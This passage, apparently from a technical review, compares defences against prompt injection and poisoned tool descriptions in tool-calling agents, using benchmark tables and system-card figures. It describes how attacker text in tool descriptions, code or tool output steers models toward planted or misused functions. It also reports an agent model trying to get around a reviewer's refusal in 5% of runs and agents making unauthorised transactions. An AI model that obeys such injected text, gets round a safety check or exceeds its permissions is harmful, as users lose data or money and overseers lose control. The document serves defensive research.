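| None | 92 / 66 / 84 / 78 | 94 / 58 / 56 / 0 | 95 / 23 / 12 / 51 | 74 / 2 / 1 / 0 |
| Similarity selection | 86 / 45 / 76 / 74 | 99 / 40 / 69 / 9 | 21 / 13 / 64 / 99 | 1 / 1 / 0 / 0 |
| Obfuscation | 92 / 48 / 84 / 80 | 87 / 87 / 55 / 0 | 94 / 38 / 28 / 19 | 35 / 3 / 0 / 0 |
| Description rewriting | 91 / 55 / 82 / 80 | 94 / 57 / 62 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 |

Similarity selection sometimes greatly increased calls to the planted function. With poisoned descriptions, Granite 3.3's rate rose from 51% to 99%. (The paper's text gives a maximum of 64% for this defence, but its table shows 99%.) The embedding model picks the same tool for every main model, and Qwen3-8B got 71% of these tasks right, so the embedding model must have picked the right tool in at least 71% of them. So Granite 3.3 often called a function that was no longer on its list, because the one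 remaining description still contained the attacker's instruction. Software that rejected unlisted function names would have stopped those calls.

Obfuscation was designed to counter the third attack and roughly halved Qwen3-8B's rate under it. But it lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 18 points when there was no attack, which fits the evidence that small models rely heavily on tool names.

Description rewriting stopped both tool attacks completely, even though the text of the third attack was also in the code that the rewriting model read. Three of the four models lost two points or less on ordinary tasks. Llama-3.2-3B lost 11 points, but it scored 67% with the same defence when the original descriptions were poisoned, so the loss may not be stable. Rewriting does not protect against attacks in the user's message.

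The other three defences are detectors based on Granite Guardian, a small model trained to recognise risky text. They raise an alarm without changing the tool-calling model's call. This table shows each detector's false alarms when there was no attack, then the share of successful attacks it caught, in percent. It also includes a fourth detector, which reads the finished call.

| What the detector reads | False alarms | Text in message | Text in descriptions | Text in descriptions and code |
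|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Tools' descriptions and code | 22 | 20–26 | 100 | 100 |
| Message and tool list, to see if they match | 47 | 100 | 44–54 | 0–50 |
| Message and finished call, to see if they match | 11–13 | 95–97 | 5–19 | 100 |

The third detector is nearly useless against poisoned tools because it flags clean inputs about as often as poisoned ones. Dolcetti and colleagues suspect that training on ordinary prose did not prepare it for function schemas. In the last column, only the Qwen3-8B results are informative, because the third attack succeeded just a few times on the other models.

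A 22% false alarm rate is less of a problem for the tool detector than for a detector that runs on every message, because a developer can scan each tool once, when adding it, and have a person review the alarms.

On these figures, combining the message detector with description rewriting might stop nearly all instances of the three attacks, with little loss of performance for most of the models. The researchers didn't test the combination, though, and each of their attacks uses the same wording in all 172 tasks, so a 100% detection rate shows only that the detector recognises that wording. Detection can be much worse when the attacker avoids obvious instructions, as with the description scanners that missed at least 97% of ContextLeak's malicious tools.

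### Comparing a description with the code

In November 2026, Song and colleagues proposed another way to use a tool's code. Their method keeps the original description but checks whether it matches what the code does:

1. A language model reads the tool's name, its code and any helper functions, and summarises what the tool does.
2. The model compares this summary with the description.
3. If the description contains an action or requirement that the code doesn't support, the method classifies the tool as poisoned.

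Suppose the description of `reschedule_event` includes an instruction to copy the user's calendar to a file first. The function's code only moves an event, so the description doesn't match it. A detector given only the description can't compare it with the code to judge whether the extra step is legitimate.

Song and colleagues tested this on 126 ordinary tools and 377 poisoned ones, which all had altered descriptions but harmless code. The table shows the error rates in percent.

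| Method | Poisoned tools missed | Ordinary tools flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with code, Qwen3-14B | 3.5 | 12.7 | 93.8 |
| Comparison with code, Qwen3-8B | 7.4 | 9.5 | 92.1 |
| Comparison with code, Phi-4 | 3.7 | 31.0 | 88.3 |
| Comparison with code, Mistral-7B | 56.2 | 15.1 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-8B reading the description alone | 0.0 | 91.3 | 77.1 |
| PromptArmor | 60.7 | 1.6 | 54.1 |
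| DataSentinel, large version | 75.1 | 0.8 | 43.5 |
| Perplexity filter | 100.0 | 0.0 | 14.3 |

The paper's text counts 15 false alarms and 16 misses for Qwen3-14B, which would be 11.9% and 4.2%. The difference doesn't affect the comparison.

Three-quarters of the tools were poisoned, so flagging every tool would score 75%. Qwen3-8B did barely better, at 77.1%, when it read only the descriptions. It scored 92.1% when it could also see the code, which is strong evidence that the code helps.

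In a real marketplace, poisoned tools are presumably much rarer. If 1% of tools were poisoned and the error rates stayed the same, the chance that a flagged tool was really poisoned would be

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.965}{0.01 \times 0.965 + 0.99 \times 0.127} \approx 0.07$$

About 13 of every 14 alarms would be false. The rate might be lower for finished products, because 14 of the 15 false alarms came from tools whose simplified code did less than their descriptions said. But some honest publishers also write descriptions containing instructions that the code doesn't support. For example, a publisher might reasonably tell the model to look up an event's title before calling `reschedule_event`.

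The method can't check a tool without its source code, and many remote MCP servers provide only the schema. Even when a publisher posts the code, the server could run something different, or the publisher could change the description after the check. Song and colleagues suggest repeating the check whenever a definition changes.

A tool can also match its description and still be unsafe. One that deletes files passes if its description says so. The method may also pass a description that is accurate but written to make models choose the tool, because the code neither supports nor contradicts claims about popularity or maintenance. The researchers didn't test such descriptions. Rewriting descriptions from the code should work better against them, because the new description would contain only what the code shows, but it would also lose any useful advice from the publisher.

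The checking model reads the attacker's text, and in two cases the injected instructions disrupted it so much that it returned no readable verdict. Attackers could also hide misleading comments in the code, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Checking the call before it runs

Watermarking, another of the defences from Dolcetti and colleagues, adds a short code to the name of every approved tool. The software calculates the code from a secret key, so an attacker can't produce a valid one. Before running a call, the software checks the code in the function name, which can stop a harmful call even if the attack has already worked on the model.

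This defence blocked every call to the planted function. The models still wrote such calls about as often as without it, so most of the users' tasks still failed. Qwen3-8B got 7% of tasks right when the attack was in the message and 5% when it was in the descriptions.

With no attack, the check rejected 1–3% of legitimate calls from three of the models but 50% from Llama-3.2-3B, which couldn't copy the codes accurately. That model's reported accuracy fell only from 66% to 59%, so the accuracy figure apparently doesn't reflect many of the rejections. A list of approved tool names, stored where the attacker can't edit it, should block the planted function without requiring the model to copy codes.

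Both methods fail if the attacker makes the model misuse an approved tool. If the calendar assistant follows an injected instruction to call `delete_event`, the call goes through because the name is valid. Many of the attacks in MCP Security Bench misuse the agent's ordinary tools for files and programs in this way.

The detector that compares the message with the finished call should help with that problem, but it caught only 5–19% of successful attacks through poisoned descriptions. Other checks look at the arguments. For example, Dong and colleagues' monitor tracks where private values came from.

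Zhang and colleagues tested MCIP, a classifier trained on examples of risky tool use. Averaged over ten models, it lowered attack success from 40% to 29%, but agents also completed fewer tasks, 49% instead of 57%. To weigh the two, the researchers multiply the share of tasks completed by the share of attacks resisted:

$$\text{NRP} = \text{PUA} \times (1 - \text{ASR})$$

PUA is performance under attack, ASR is the attack success rate and NRP is net resilient performance. MCIP raised the average only from 33.7% to 34.9%, and it lowered GPT-5's from 53.0% to 46.7%. Some tasks were lost because blocking an unneeded parameter can leave a call without an argument that the tool requires. The formula treats a failed task and a successful attack as equally bad, but an application that handles payments might accept many more failed tasks to prevent one theft.

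OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's safety tests, describes a second model that reviews certain commands in the coding agent Codex and can refuse to run them. After a refusal, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of test runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

The other check is a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to ask for the user's approval, such as before a purchase. OpenAI tested it on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The policy lowered the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The policy is text in the model's input, so it works only if the model follows it. A program that always stopped purchases until the user approved them wouldn't depend on the model's judgement.

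### Limiting the model to a list of choices

Another idea is to use a model that can't write free text. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, receives a situation and a fixed list of actions, and returns one action along with a probability for each. It can't invent a function, but it can still choose a harmful one from the list.

In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) tested whether injected text can influence that choice. They adapted 510 cases from InjecAgent, an older indirect-injection benchmark, by combining 17 user tasks with 30 attacker goals. In each case, Jev had just received a tool's output containing the attacker's text. Its three options were usually to finish the task, call the same tool again or call the tool the attacker wanted.

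The original attack text raised the average probability of the attacker's tool by about 4 percentage points, but Jev chose that tool in only 9 cases (1.8%). When the attack text also included an instruction to ignore previous instructions, Jev never chose it. The same instruction makes attacks on some text-generating agents stronger.

Wu and Lim then let an automated attacker see Jev's probabilities and try up to 24 rewrites per case. Counting the best attempt in each case, the average probability of Jev choosing the attacker's tool rose from 4.3% to 8.4%. They counted a final attack as successful only if Jev chose the attacker's tool in at least three of five new trials. Successes rose from 9 to 18 cases, or 3.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 10%.

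The interval is wide because the successes were concentrated in a few kinds of case. In 14 of the 18 successful attacks, the attacker's goal was to dispatch emergency services. In the other four and one of these 14, the attacker had written 85–91% of the tool's output. When the attacker's text was part of a longer output and Jev initially favoured the safe action by a clear margin, 1 of 468 attacks succeeded.

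These rates are low, but they don't show that the fixed list protects Jev. Wu and Lim didn't test a text-generating model on the same cases, and Jev's training or the very short list of options may explain the result. A good test would give one model the same cases with and without a fixed list of actions.

The experiment also covers only function selection. Even if the assistant correctly chooses `propose_new_time`, an attacker could still try to influence the recipient and message arguments.

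### Training the model to resist

Developers can also train the model to ignore injected instructions. StruQ and SecAlign do this, with mixed results against the tool attacks described earlier. Large AI companies now train their models against automated attackers and publish the results.

OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red to supply attacks for both training and testing GPT-6 Astra. In the company's own tests, the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. It also resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-priority instructions. These results may be better than they would be against an attacker the model hadn't trained on.

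An outside company, Gray Swan, tested the model on 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions. The attacks covered coding, computer use and tool use, and were designed to make the agent do things like steal data or send money. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one attempt would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Repeated attempts make a successful attack much more likely. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, as in OpenAI's test, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's figure is higher, probably because people had already selected those attacks for strength. A real attacker can often try more than 15 times.

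Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a Gray Swan benchmark. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research organisation Simula, disputes the overall impression. It says the same card shows that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, but puts this beneath a reassuring headline. Both claims could be true, because a model can improve on one set of attacks and get worse on another.

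OpenAI's tests of indirect injection may include tool descriptions, but none of these published figures separates them from other sources of injected text. OpenAI has also stopped reporting an older test of search and function calling because recent models score almost perfectly on it. GPT-5 resisted nearly all fake user messages in tool outputs but followed about half of the instructions in tool descriptions, so a single score for all placements could hide a serious weakness in GPT-6 Astra too.
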